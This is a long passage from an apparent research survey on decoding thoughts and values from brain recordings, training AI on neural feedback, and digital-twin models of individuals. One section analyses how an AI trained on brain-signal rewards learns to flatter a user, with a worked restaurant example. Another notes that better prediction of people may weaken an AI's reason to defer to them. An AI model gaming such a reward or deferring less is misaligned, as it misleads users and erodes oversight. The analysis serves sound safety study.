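Work from 2026 could shorten the process further. *RABBiT* (Moussa, 2026) presents a model that predicts how people's brains respond to speech, tested on 324 people. Its predictions were accurate for people it had no data from, and improved with ten minutes of a person's own data. RABBiT only predicts brain responses and does not decode them, but Tang's team needed 16 hours of scanning per volunteer for that prediction step. For pictures, *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) describes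 a decoder that works on new people and different scanners without retraining. Decoding is harder when there is no data at all from the person, a problem *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) calls "largely unsolved".

Data from the person being decoded still gives the best results. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025), which used 13.5 hours of data from each of eight people, found that adding hours per person helped more than adding people. Banville and colleagues had found the same with pictures. Sentences with rich meaning were also harder to decode, and these probably include sentences about what someone cares about.

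### Scenes, seen and remembered

Many thoughts are not in words. For *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) scanned six people for about 17 hours each as they watched, and later remembered, short silent videos. Other people wrote 20 captions for each video, and a language model turned these into numbers. A linear decoder learned to predict the numbers from brain activity. To turn a prediction into text, the program started from a meaningless placeholder, tried replacement words, and kept the versions whose numbers best matched the prediction. After 100 rounds, this usually produced a sentence.

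The descriptions were good enough to pick the right video out of 100 about half the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing. For videos that people remembered with their eyes closed, the figure was nearly 40 percent in the best participants. Shuffling the words of a description made it a worse match, so the decoder had captured some of the difference between a bird eating a snake and a snake eating a bird. Tang's decoder had been weak on this point. But the videos mostly showed ordinary events, and Horikawa could not rule out that the method favours typical scenes and would fail on unusual ones, such as a man biting a dog.

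Leaving out data from the brain's language areas hardly reduced decoding accuracy. This makes it less likely that thoughts are private as long as a person doesn't put them into words.

The descriptions rarely mentioned emotions because the decoder had not been trained to detect them. Horikawa had asked the caption writers to describe what was visible and leave out their reactions. He regards the output as an interpretation shaped by the captions, the language model and the choice of videos, not as a pure readout of the brain. To describe values, a decoder would need examples labelled with values, and nobody has such examples.

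Picture decoders have improved as well. The Brain-IT system predicts an image's layout and content from fMRI and passes both to an image generator, according to Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity* (November 2026). D'Oleire Uquillas's *Reading Minds (Almost)* reports that a Princeton group has produced rough versions of what someone is looking at within seconds. These pictures show what a person is looking at, but little about what the person thinks of it.

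### Typed sentences, and a gain that needed no brain

Researchers at Meta used brain activity recorded from outside the skull to decode sentences people were typing (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*). Thirty-five skilled typists in Spain read a sentence of five to eight words, memorised it, and typed it without seeing the letters. A program called Brain2Qwerty analysed half a second of brain activity around each keystroke, then used the rest of the sentence and a language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia to correct its guesses.

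*Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (Levy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with magnetoencephalography, the program got 29 percent of characters wrong on average, ranging from 18 percent for the best participant to 47 percent for the weakest. With EEG, the average was 65 percent. Surgical implants are much more accurate. One that decoded attempted handwriting in 2021 had an error rate below 6 percent.

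Brain2Qwerty is the most accurate of these non-invasive text decoders partly because typing is a movement. An earlier version, *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), found that the decoding depends on motor processes, although typing errors suggested that some higher-level thinking contributes too. Brain2Qwerty is promising as a communication aid, but it recovers text that a person is already typing, so it is weak evidence that anyone can read thoughts people keep to themselves.

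Some of the apparent progress in decoding words that people hear came from a timing shortcut. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, trained a network on data from 723 people and improved on earlier methods. The network received a three-second stretch of recording for each word and processed all the words of a sentence together. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, noticed that neighbouring stretches overlap, so a network can line up the shared parts to work out how long each word lasted. This helps it guess the word, because "the", for example, is shorter than most words. They tested this with recordings of one person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech.

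| What the network received | Accuracy on the 50 most frequent words |
|---|---|
| Real recordings, all words of a sentence together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signals with no brain activity, overlapping in the same way | 22.0% |
| Only the time between words | 22.9% |
| Real recordings, each word separately | 9.5% |
| Artificial signals with no overlap | 5.8% |

Nearly all of the gain from processing words together could therefore have come from timing. The same was true in data from 32 more people.

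Jayalath and Parker Jones then had the network decode each word separately, combined its outputs from five occasions when the person heard the word, and added a language model. This got 36.6 percent of words wrong, compared with 65.6 percent from a single occasion. The program chose from 92 words and was given the start time of each word the person heard, and nobody would know those times for a private thought.

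*The Capacity of Thought* (2026) reports a similar failure in a system that goes directly from fMRI to text. The system did slightly worse with brain data than without, because it relied on its language model's predictions of which words usually come next. This is a particular danger for decoding values, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people care about. A decoder with a weak brain signal could produce a fluent and plausible account of someone's values that would fit almost anyone. Running the decoder again without the brain data would expose the problem.

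### Inner speech and what leaks

*Inner speech* is the voice many people hear in their heads when they think in words. Training a decoder on it is difficult because only the thinker knows which words they thought, and stopping to report them changes the thought. Researchers therefore give people words to imagine or, as in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), to read silently. Results from scalp sensors are hard to trust so far. Before *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (2026) applied the same decoder to three public datasets, no published deep-learning design had been tested on more than one.

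Implanted electrodes give much clearer results. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with four people with severe speech impairments from motor neurone disease or a stroke. They already had small grids of electrodes in their motor cortex, which controls movement, so that computers could decode their attempts to speak.

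The researchers first compared participants' brain activity as they tried to say, imagined saying, heard or read seven short words. Each word produced a similar pattern in every condition, but the pattern was weaker when participants only imagined, heard or read the word. For one participant, a decoder identified 72.6 percent of imagined words and 97.9 percent of attempted ones. Guessing would be right 14.3 percent of the time.

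Three participants then imagined whole sentences, which a computer decoded in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got 14, 24 and 33 percent of the words wrong. Two of them also used a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates between 26 and 54 percent. They preferred imagining speech to attempting it, which is tiring for someone with partial paralysis.

All of this was speech the participants meant the computer to decode. The researchers also looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for:

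- One participant memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The electrodes picked up the directions while she was waiting, apparently because she was repeating them to herself. They did not when she had only one arrow to remember, or a drawing of the same movements.
- Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen. The decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.
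- Participants thought about prompts such as a favourite film quote. The decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but mostly gibberish.

Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. But a decoder trained only on attempted speech decoded imagined sentences better than chance, so an ordinary speech implant might reveal inner speech that its user did not intend to share.

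The researchers tested two ways to prevent unintended decoding of inner speech. The first uses a difference in brain activity between attempted and imagined speech. The researchers labelled imagined sentences as silence during training, which taught a decoder to ignore them without making it worse at decoding attempted speech. They have tried this only on stored recordings. The second is for people who want to communicate by inner speech. The computer decodes nothing until the person imagines a chosen keyword. In live tests with one participant, it correctly detected the keyword or its absence 98.75 percent of the time.

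*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech implants, argues that a device should decode only when its user intends to communicate. Both protections serve that purpose, but they guard against accidental decoding, not against misuse by whoever controls the device. The computer has to monitor the person's inner speech all the time to detect the keyword. A decoder that ignores imagined sentences still leaves them in the raw recordings, and somebody could train another decoder to find them.

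### Whether speech implants read only motor commands

*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and brain implants, argues that a speech implant only restores "a broken wire between intention and action", because it intercepts a command on its way to the muscles. According to the essay, private thoughts arise in other parts of the brain and "remain untouched". If so, limiting devices to the motor cortex would protect users from having their minds read.

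Kunz and colleagues' results contradict the strong form of this claim, since the arrows and the counting were private and showed up in the motor cortex. Other research helps explain why they showed up there. *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* found that the brain prepares for an imagined sound much as it prepares for a movement, and suggests that inner speech may be "a kind of action". Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, had eight people imagine syllables softly or loudly, and found more activity in speech motor areas when the inner voice was louder.

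The essay is still right about a lot. Attempted speech is usually easier to decode, and the only inner speech that clearly leaked was a short list or a count that someone was holding in mind. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) concludes that researchers have yet to establish reliable, unconstrained communication by imagined speech. Some people report little inner speech at all, and scientists disagree about how much thinking happens in words. For now, an implant in the motor cortex is more likely to reveal that someone is silently counting than to reveal their opinion of another person.

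### Passing thoughts and standing values

Even if these decoders became perfect, they would record only what passes through someone's mind, whereas a value is a lasting disposition to care about something and act accordingly. Someone who values honesty still does so while asleep or watching a film. They may go for months without thinking about honesty, and may never have put it into words. The value shows when a lie would be useful and they don't tell it, so the transcript of a week without such a temptation might contain no trace of it.

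Many thoughts also conflict with a person's values. A new father on a balcony may suddenly picture himself dropping the baby, and be horrified. A decoder like Horikawa's, which was trained to describe scenes but not people's reactions to them, would describe what he pictured but not his horror, which is better evidence of what he values. Counting how often a thought occurs would not help much either, because people often return to the thoughts they most want to be rid of.

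Inner speech can be dishonest too. Fred told himself that somebody had to stop Steve from hurting people, and he believed it. An accurate transcript of his inner speech on the day he made his decision would record this public-spirited reason, and an AI that treated the transcript as a statement of his values would repeat his mistake about himself.

Recording for months would help with some of this, because it might show which thoughts a person acts on, which they push away, and when Fred's anger at Steve began. But pushing a thought away is itself a mental event that someone has to interpret, and interpreting it requires one of Armstrong's normative assumptions, as it did for the woman choosing between cake and salad.

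A researcher could also ask the person to think about what matters most to them, and decode the answer. With today's implants, the large-vocabulary decoder would get at least a quarter of the words wrong. Even without errors, the answer would be a self-report, which most people can give by speaking.

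## Experiments that train AI systems on brain signals

Developers usually adapt a language model to people's wishes with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the language model to give answers with higher predicted ratings.

In January 2026, Donoso proposed recording the raters' brains as well, a method he called *reinforcement learning from human brain*. A person would read an answer while a scanner or an EEG headset picked up value signals, and training would use both the rating and the signal:

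training score = predicted rating + α × brain signal − β × drift

The number α sets how much the brain signal counts. Drift is how far the model has moved from its starting version, and β sets the penalty for it, as in ordinary RLHF. During training, the model writes far more answers than anyone could read in a scanner, so another program would have to predict the brain signal for most of them. Donoso also suggests using brain signals less directly, with signs of confidence giving some ratings more weight and signs of surprise picking out answers that deserve a closer look.

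His second method would record people while they reason. If a recording suggested that someone doubted their current approach, the model would learn to consider another approach at that point. Hard problems can take days, far longer than a person can spend in a scanner, so researchers would probably have to break them into small steps.

The proposal rests only partly on experiments. Value signals appear in fMRI recordings, and EEG signals have guided robots, but the idea that value signals would teach a language model something that ratings do not is a conjecture. Donoso also says that existing results cannot show how much brain data the method would need. The reasoning method has even less support. Donoso found one study that used recordings from a relevant brain region to guide a model on a decision-making task.

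### Robots and game players that learn from error responses

Most existing experiments use a simpler signal. When people see a mistake, their EEG usually shows a brief dip in voltage called an *error-related potential*. It takes no effort to produce, so a person could in principle correct a machine just by watching it. Iturrate and colleagues used EEG signals as rewards for a robot in 2010, and Donoso lists several similar later studies.

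In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) had five people watch a program play three simple grid games, including a maze. The program moved every 1.5 seconds, and a decoder used the EEG to detect whether the person had seen a wrong move. A decoder trained on one game also worked on the others, though less well. This is useful because researchers need to know the right moves to train a decoder, and they may not know them in a new task.

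At first, the program used a person's response to every move it made during training, which took about 2,070 responses per person for the maze. A later version needed only about 506 responses per person. People watched 20 sample games before training began, and the program learned a reward function from their error responses. The program learned the maze 2.25 times faster than it did with no human feedback.

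The game's own score was also part of the reward:

reward = game score + 3e^(−n/80) × brain-derived reward

Here n is the number of games the program has played. The multiplier on the brain-derived reward starts at 3 and falls to 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240. The brain signal therefore speeds up early learning, but the game's score determines what the program finally learns to do.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether people could give the same feedback by pressing keys. They asked online workers to label each move in a maze as right or wrong, and dropped those who labelled fewer than half the moves. At one move every 1.5 seconds, the remaining workers correctly labelled 74 percent of right moves but only 53 percent of wrong ones. In an analysis covering 12 people, the EEG decoder was about 70 percent accurate on right moves and 73 percent on wrong ones. The decoder was much better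 at detecting errors at this speed, but the comparison is not fair because the workers were different people, and most said they would need between 1.5 and 3 seconds per move, or longer, to label everything correctly. The researchers also did not train a program on the key presses, so nobody knows how such a program would have compared with the one trained on EEG.

The decoder was slightly better at detecting a wrong move (77 percent) than a failure to move when needed (72 percent). A machine that learned only from this signal might therefore be corrected slightly less often for harmful inaction than for harmful action.

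Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used error responses to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down without hitting the objects around it. A decoder estimated the probability that a person had noticed an error, and the arm received a higher reward when this probability was lower. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 percent of attempts. It never succeeded when it was only rewarded for finishing and penalized for collisions. It succeeded in 54 percent of attempts with detailed rewards hand-designed by engineers.

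The decoder was usually 70 to 90 percent accurate, though for some people it did little better than chance. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from a signal this unreliable. The data cannot support Kim and colleagues' suggestion that the arm also learned people's unspoken preferences, such as keeping well clear of obstacles. The EEG came from an older experiment in which 12 people watched a different robot, so it contains nobody's reaction to how this arm moved.

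Another group uses *functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (fNIRS), which shines light through the scalp to measure blood oxygen near the brain's surface. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) matched these signals to how well a machine was performing, as a first step towards training on them. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) then used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm to pick up a cube. These people had either controlled the arm themselves or watched it make good and bad moves about equally often.

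The effect depended on where the signal entered the learning process. Adding it to the arm's estimates of how well each action would turn out in the long run helped most. Using it to choose which past experiences the arm should practise on helped a little. Adding it to the reward made little or no difference, which is discouraging for Donoso, whose formula puts the brain signal in the reward. Kim and colleagues did find that adding a brain signal to the reward helped, so the result may depend on the task and on what other rewards the machine receives. The signal improved learning only early in training, until the arm succeeded in more than a fifth of its attempts.

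Santaniello and colleagues checked that the gains came from the brain data by adding noise to the decoder's output. The gains shrank towards zero as the noise increased, which rules out the extra components alone as the cause. They did not compare brain signals with other kinds of human feedback.

In all of these experiments, someone other than the person wearing the sensor decided what counted as an error. Santaniello and colleagues, for example, labelled brain activity by comparing the arm's moves with those of a nearly perfect controller, and they acknowledge that a participant may have judged the moves differently. They would have applied the same standard to someone who preferred a slower, gentler arm or who saw no point in moving the cube. The decoders learned to detect failures to reach a given goal, which is useful for training a robot but doesn't reveal which goals a person has.

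### Satisfaction with pictures

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, came closer to measuring a preference. Ten people looked at 130 AI-generated pictures, each with the written request for it, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. A decoder predicted their answers correctly 81 percent of the time from EEG recorded just before the button press. Each reading provides about 0.29 bits of information, by the same calculation as for the choice experiments.

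Participants rated each picture twice, and the researchers excluded pictures whose two ratings disagreed. This gave the decoder cleaner examples but removed the cases in which people were unsure, where a second source of information would be most valuable.

The researchers then connected the decoder to several image generators. If the EEG suggested that someone was dissatisfied, a language model examined the picture and rewrote the request, and the generator made a new picture. With GPT-4o's image generator, people were satisfied with 65 percent of the first pictures and 92 percent of the final ones. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older generator, satisfaction rose from 3 to 28 percent.

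The EEG may have contributed little to these gains. The language model had access to both the request and the picture, so it could have detected without the EEG that a picture of "seven ice cubes and three coins" contained the wrong number of coins. Zhang and colleagues compared the final pictures with the first ones, but not with pictures that the language model had revised equally often without brain data. They argue that steady improvement over five rounds shows that the EEG guided the process, but the same improvement would appear if each rewrite tended to be better than the last.

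In this experiment, the EEG only determined whether to try again, so no model learned from the brain signals. Donoso cites the experiment as possible early evidence for using brain signals in alignment. The method's most convincing use is for people who cannot speak or press a button. Zhang and colleagues hope to help this group, but all ten participants were healthy.

### Moral judgements in the scanner

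A small group of alignment researchers tried to improve language models' moral reasoning with brain data. They used existing fMRI recordings of people who had read short stories about moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated each act on a four-point scale. An earlier project had condensed the brain activity for each story into 1,024 numbers, and the researchers trained four BERT-type language models, all small by current standards, to predict those numbers. They then tested the models on everyday moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark.

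Across 450 training runs, models trained on both the brain scans and the ETHICS dataset did about as well as models trained on ETHICS alone, with no consistent benefit from the scans. The largest improvement, 2.5 percent for one of the four models, was within the margin of error.

This is weak evidence against the idea, because the models may not have learned much from the scans. If they had, their internal activity should have become more similar to the recorded brain activity, but it did not. The researchers called the attempt inconclusive. They had hoped to show that a model learned more from the scans than from the participants' four-point ratings. That would have been the most informative comparison, but they did not test whether the ratings alone would help.

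### The wider case, and what the data cost

Mineault and colleagues give a broader reason to train AI on brain recordings. A system that represented the world more as people do might learn from fewer examples and behave more sensibly in unfamiliar situations. They recommend recording people as they make moral and social decisions, and suggest games that require cooperation or bargaining, such as Diplomacy. In 2024, they knew of no attempt to train a model on existing recordings of people playing games. They also discuss inferring the brain's reward functions by combining evidence from neural networks, behaviour and evolution. This would require the kind of normative assumptions Armstrong described.

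Other alignment researchers are interested in brain recordings as a source of more and better data. A person answering questions for half an hour produces a few pages of text. A recording of their brain during that time would contain far more data, though nobody has worked out how much of it would be meaningful. A model that learned to predict the recording along with the words might also reach its answers in a more human way. A recording might also capture several reactions to an answer at once, such as amusement, disgust and excitement, whereas people would find it hard to rate every answer on 15 separate scales.

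The same researchers have doubts about this approach, partly because they would have to match each signal to what people say they feel, and because some of the relevant regions lie deep in the brain, where scalp sensors pick up little. Asking people for a rating from 1 to 10 might work just as well, and facial expressions, pupil size and heart rate are easier to record. More information about people could also make some AI systems less safe. A system designed to defer to people because it is unsure what they want has less reason to defer once it can predict them accurately.

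Cost is another problem. Mineault and colleagues use 10 bits per second as a benchmark for recording methods. They think fMRI might reach it, but consider it too expensive to scale up because it needs special rooms, technicians and coolant for the magnets. Their remaining candidates are implanted electrodes, electrodes on the brain's surface, and ultrasound, but not EEG or fNIRS, which nearly all the experiments above used. They also recommend recording each person for at least ten hours to overcome noise.

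Figures from earlier experiments give a rough estimate of the cost of a useful label. Banville and colleagues' best picture dataset cost about $820 per hour of scanning. At that rate, if a person in a scanner judged one answer every 28 seconds, the pace of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, each judgement would cost a little over $6. A decoder that was right 61 percent of the time, as in the better fMRI experiments on snacks and other goods, would need at least 29 of these judgements, costing about $185, to provide the one bit of information that the person could give by pressing a button once.

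EEG is much cheaper, and Donoso expects that adding a headset to an ordinary rating session would add little to its cost. At the accuracy Zhang and colleagues achieved, three or four readings would carry as much information as one truthful answer. But in a rating session the developers already have the person's answer, so the headset is worth paying for only if it provides information the answer doesn't. None of the experiments has measured whether it does.

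### When the AI learns to produce the signal

Reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that raises the reward. If the reward includes a brain signal, an AI can raise it by giving people what they want or by producing the signal in some other way.

Suppose Fred asks an AI whether his plan for a restaurant will make money. An honest answer would tell him that the rent will eat up his profits. A flattering one would praise his originality and mention the rent in passing. Fred wants to know the truth, so he rates the honest answer higher, but praise is pleasant and his value signal is much stronger when he reads the flattering one. With made-up scores between 0 and 1, Donoso's formula gives the following results, leaving out the penalty for drift:

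| Answer | Fred's rating | Brain signal | Score with α = 0 | Score with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.05 |

Training on ratings alone favours honesty, but training favours flattery once α rises above about 0.29. Flattering answers then score higher, so training makes them more common, even if the AI has no intention of flattering Fred and no information about his brain. As a result, Fred opens a restaurant that loses money.

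A better decoder would not prevent this, because the signal in the example is accurate and Fred does enjoy the praise. It would reduce a separate problem, though. The program that predicts brain signals will make mistakes, and an AI trained on its predictions may find answers that score highly only because of those mistakes and might please nobody.

Ratings can be gamed too, since people sometimes reward answers that flatter them. But Fred can recognise flattery and lower his rating, whereas he cannot easily stop himself from feeling pleased. Donoso considers it an advantage that some value signals are automatic, because this gives them "a degree of objectivity and immediacy". When the signal is being gamed, however, this is a weakness, because Fred has no chance to discount his first reaction. The crowd forecasts by Genevsky and colleagues give reason for concern, because the signal that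 worked best in them was an early emotional response.

The experiments so far provide almost no evidence about how likely this failure is, because none gave an AI much opportunity to game the signal. The program in Xu et al. could only move around a grid. Kim et al. and Santaniello et al. used old recordings, so their robots could not affect anyone's brain. The image generators in Zhang et al. interacted with people but did not learn from the results.

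### Proposed remedies

The most common suggestion is to combine the brain signal with explicit ratings, and Donoso intends brain data to supplement ratings. The restaurant example shows that keeping the rating in the formula protects Fred only if α is small. Giving each answer the lower of its two scores would make things worse, though it seems stricter. The honest answer would score 0.2 and the flattering one 0.6, because unwelcome truths produce weak value signals.

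Donoso's idea of weighting the ratings by signs of confidence looks safer. Training would then not reward an answer just for being pleasant, although answers that made people feel sure of themselves would influence it more. He does not test this or any other combination, and none of the experiments above trained a system on brain signals and explicit ratings together.

Two of the experiments combined brain signals with rewards from the task itself, and their results differ on how much influence the brain signal should have. Xu and colleagues found that training was more stable when that influence faded over time. Kim and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and their robot did best with 0.7. Since neither machine could please or flatter anyone, these results don't show what weight would be safe for a system that talks to people.

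Xu and colleagues also designed their method to tolerate decoding errors by treating each decoded response as probable instead of certain. They tested it with recordings from two people, for whom the decoder was right 71 and 78 percent of the time. In both cases, the program learned faster than it did with a simpler method. This approach helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but errors caused by flattery don't cancel out because flattery raises the signal in the same direction every time.

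The drift penalty in Donoso's formula should slow gaming, because it discourages large changes to the model. But a model that already flatters people occasionally would need to change very little to do it more often.

Developers could also keep making new recordings as the AI changes. Kim and colleagues kept their decoder fixed during training for stability, but a system trained against a fixed decoder for long enough may learn to give answers that score well only because of the decoder's errors. New recordings of people reading the latest answers would reveal these cases. They would not reveal the flattery, because Fred's brain would still respond to the praise. To detect that, the developers would have to ask him some months later whether the advice had been good.

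## Models of individual people, from interviews to brain emulation

Researchers can model a person's mind without brain recordings, which are expensive and noisy, by using other evidence about the person, such as a conversation. Several groups have given a language model a record of what somebody said about themselves, asked it to answer new questions as that person would, and compared its answers with the person's own.

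### A two-hour interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. Each did a voice interview of about two hours with an AI, covering their life story and their views on social issues, with follow-up questions generated as they talked. Participants spoke 6,491 words on average. They then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes), a personality test, five economic games for real money, and five published psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

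The researchers put a person's interview transcript, survey answers or both into a language model's instructions and told it to imitate that person. They withheld the answers it had to predict and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. They first used GPT-4o and have since rerun the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

People don't always agree with themselves, so a raw score is hard to interpret. Park and colleagues therefore compare the model with the participant's own consistency:

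corrected accuracy = (how often the model matches the person) ÷ (how often the person matches their own earlier answers)

If a model matches 68 percent of Fred's answers, and Fred matches 80 percent of his earlier answers, the model's corrected accuracy is 68 ÷ 80 = 85 percent. This is also the figure most often quoted from the study's first version.

A corrected score of 100 percent would not mean that the model was perfect. Suppose Fred has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but carelessly gives the other answer one time in ten. If he is asked twice, his answers will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always gave his settled view would match his answers 90 percent of the time, for a corrected score of 110 percent (0.9 ÷ 0.82). People studying values want to know the settled view, and a person's consistency is only a rough benchmark for how well a model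 predicts it.

The correction has a bigger problem at the low end of the scale, because a model can score well without any information about the person. In the table of survey results, the last column shows how much of the gap each method closes between the score from giving everybody the sample's most common answer and participants' own consistency (79.5 percent).

| What the prediction used | Answers matched | Corrected accuracy | Share of the distance covered |
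|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | none |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey, plus training on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

Demographics were nearly useless, but the interview helped considerably. It didn't need to be long, since removing a random 80 percent of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. This is partly because people answer survey questions in passing. Interviewees stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no boss.

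The simulations did poorly at predicting choices in economic games, where participants decided how much money to share, whether to trust a stranger and whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average. Simulations given only demographics did no worse than those given interviews and surveys, and they tracked differences between people slightly better. All the simulations tended towards the choice that earns the most money.

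The games were the one part of the study in which generosity cost participants something. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. If so, the simulations learned how people describe themselves, and Fred's description of himself left out his hatred of Steve. (Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.)

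### Whether a digital twin resembles its own person

Researchers call a language model loaded with one person's data a *digital twin*. The most widely used public dataset for building digital twins is *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which put roughly 500 questions to each of 2,058 Americans over four sessions. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and shopping. The twins predicted people's answers to withheld questions with 71.7 percent accuracy. When people answered the same questions again, they matched their own earlier answers with 81.7 percent accuracy. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the twins a corrected accuracy of about 88 percent. Random guessing was 59.2 percent accurate, partly because the measure gives credit for near misses.

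Many of the same people then took part in 19 new studies for *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or accept being hired by an algorithm. The twins used hundreds of answers from each person, but their average accuracy was 0.748 out of 1, barely above the 0.746 for models given only the person's demographics. A model given no information about anyone scored 0.734.

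Twins do slightly better on correlation, which measures whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. Suppose two people of the same age and background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both. Their twins might answer 3 and 5, which is just as far from the truth but puts the two people in the right order. The average correlation for twins was still weak, at 0.20 compared with 0.145 for demographics.

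The twins were also too alike, with answers that varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed from its own person's by 0.25 on average but from the demographic model's by only 0.13, so the twins were closer to stereotypes than to the people they represented. They were more accurate for participants who were educated, well paid and politically moderate, and worse at telling people apart on political questions or where one answer was more socially acceptable.

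Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out what the twins were missing. They split each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular leaning on this question + noise

Some people give high answers to nearly everything, which is a general tendency. Others like jazz more than most people do, or coriander less, and these are particular leanings. Most of what makes one person's values different from another's would have to be in this third part, the particular leanings.

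Participants in the Twin-2K-500 study answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the researchers could separate stable differences between people from noise. After subtracting the average answers, they found that 39 percent of the remaining variance was noise, 6 percent was general tendency and 55 percent was particular leanings. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent of the particular leanings, while the digital twins recovered about 10 percent.

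So people can supply the information, but the twins mostly lack it. Predicting the average answer beat the language model in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined. In the larger study, training models on people's answers made the twins vary almost as much as real people, but the twins captured even less about which person held which view.

A group of twins can still look realistic, because shuffling their answers among the people they model would leave every average unchanged. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that twins often reproduced the average effects of experiments but revealed little about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and richer information did not reliably fix this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same weakness in predicting personality from people's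 writing, where low average error often came from guesses close to the population average.

Park's simulations did better, beating the most common answer by 13.5 points. They also matched their own person more often (73 percent) than they matched a simulation that had no information about anyone (64 percent). A better language model may be part of the reason, but in Peng's tests newer models did no better than GPT-4.1. The kind of question seems to matter more. Park's main test used attitude questions, and the model's instructions included surveys with many similar questions. Ahn and colleagues found a similar difference. The particular leanings the twins recovered made up 13.4 percent of the variance on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 percent on 29 other questions. A model can apparently predict what someone thinks about a subject if that person has already said something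 close to it.

### Copying how a person decides

Researchers judge all these models by their answers, regardless of how the models produce them. *Centaur* takes the same approach on a larger scale. Its developers trained Llama 3.1, an open language model, on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the collection contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicts the choices of people it was not trained on, including in some new experiments.

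Critics such as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers object that this doesn't make Centaur a model of the mind. For example, it can recall far longer strings of digits than people can, which suggests that it reaches human-like answers in some other way. Digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur also did worse than twins built on GPT, although the researchers say the cause could be the older Llama model underneath or how they formatted the questions. Centaur learned mainly to predict what people do in experiments, which is a different skill from telling one person from another.

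Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to copy the process people use to make decisions. Their example is choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. People often simplify this choice. Some consider only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many, and others just count how many considerations favour each patient.

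The model therefore works in two steps. It first learns a rule for each feature, h, which may leave the feature as it is, shrink large differences, apply a threshold or ignore it. It then adds up the results for each patient and turns the difference into a probability:

score(patient) = h₁(age) + h₂(dependents) + …

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A)))

Suppose a woman choosing between patients cares only whether they have any dependents. She has no preference between a patient with one child and an otherwise similar patient with four. A model that gives each child a fixed weight could predict most of her past choices if these were mainly between patients with children and patients without, but it would wrongly predict that she strongly prefers the parent of four. Extrapolation depends on cases like this, where two models give the same predictions for past choices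 but different predictions for a new one.

Cousins and colleagues report that their models predict kidney decisions at least as well as earlier methods, and that a person can read the learned rules, which is more than Centaur offers. But knowing the rule doesn't settle what the woman values, just as a perfect recording didn't in the cake and salad example. She may ignore the number of children because she thinks every parent has an equal claim, or because counting is tiring and she is in a hurry.

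### Questions with no answer key

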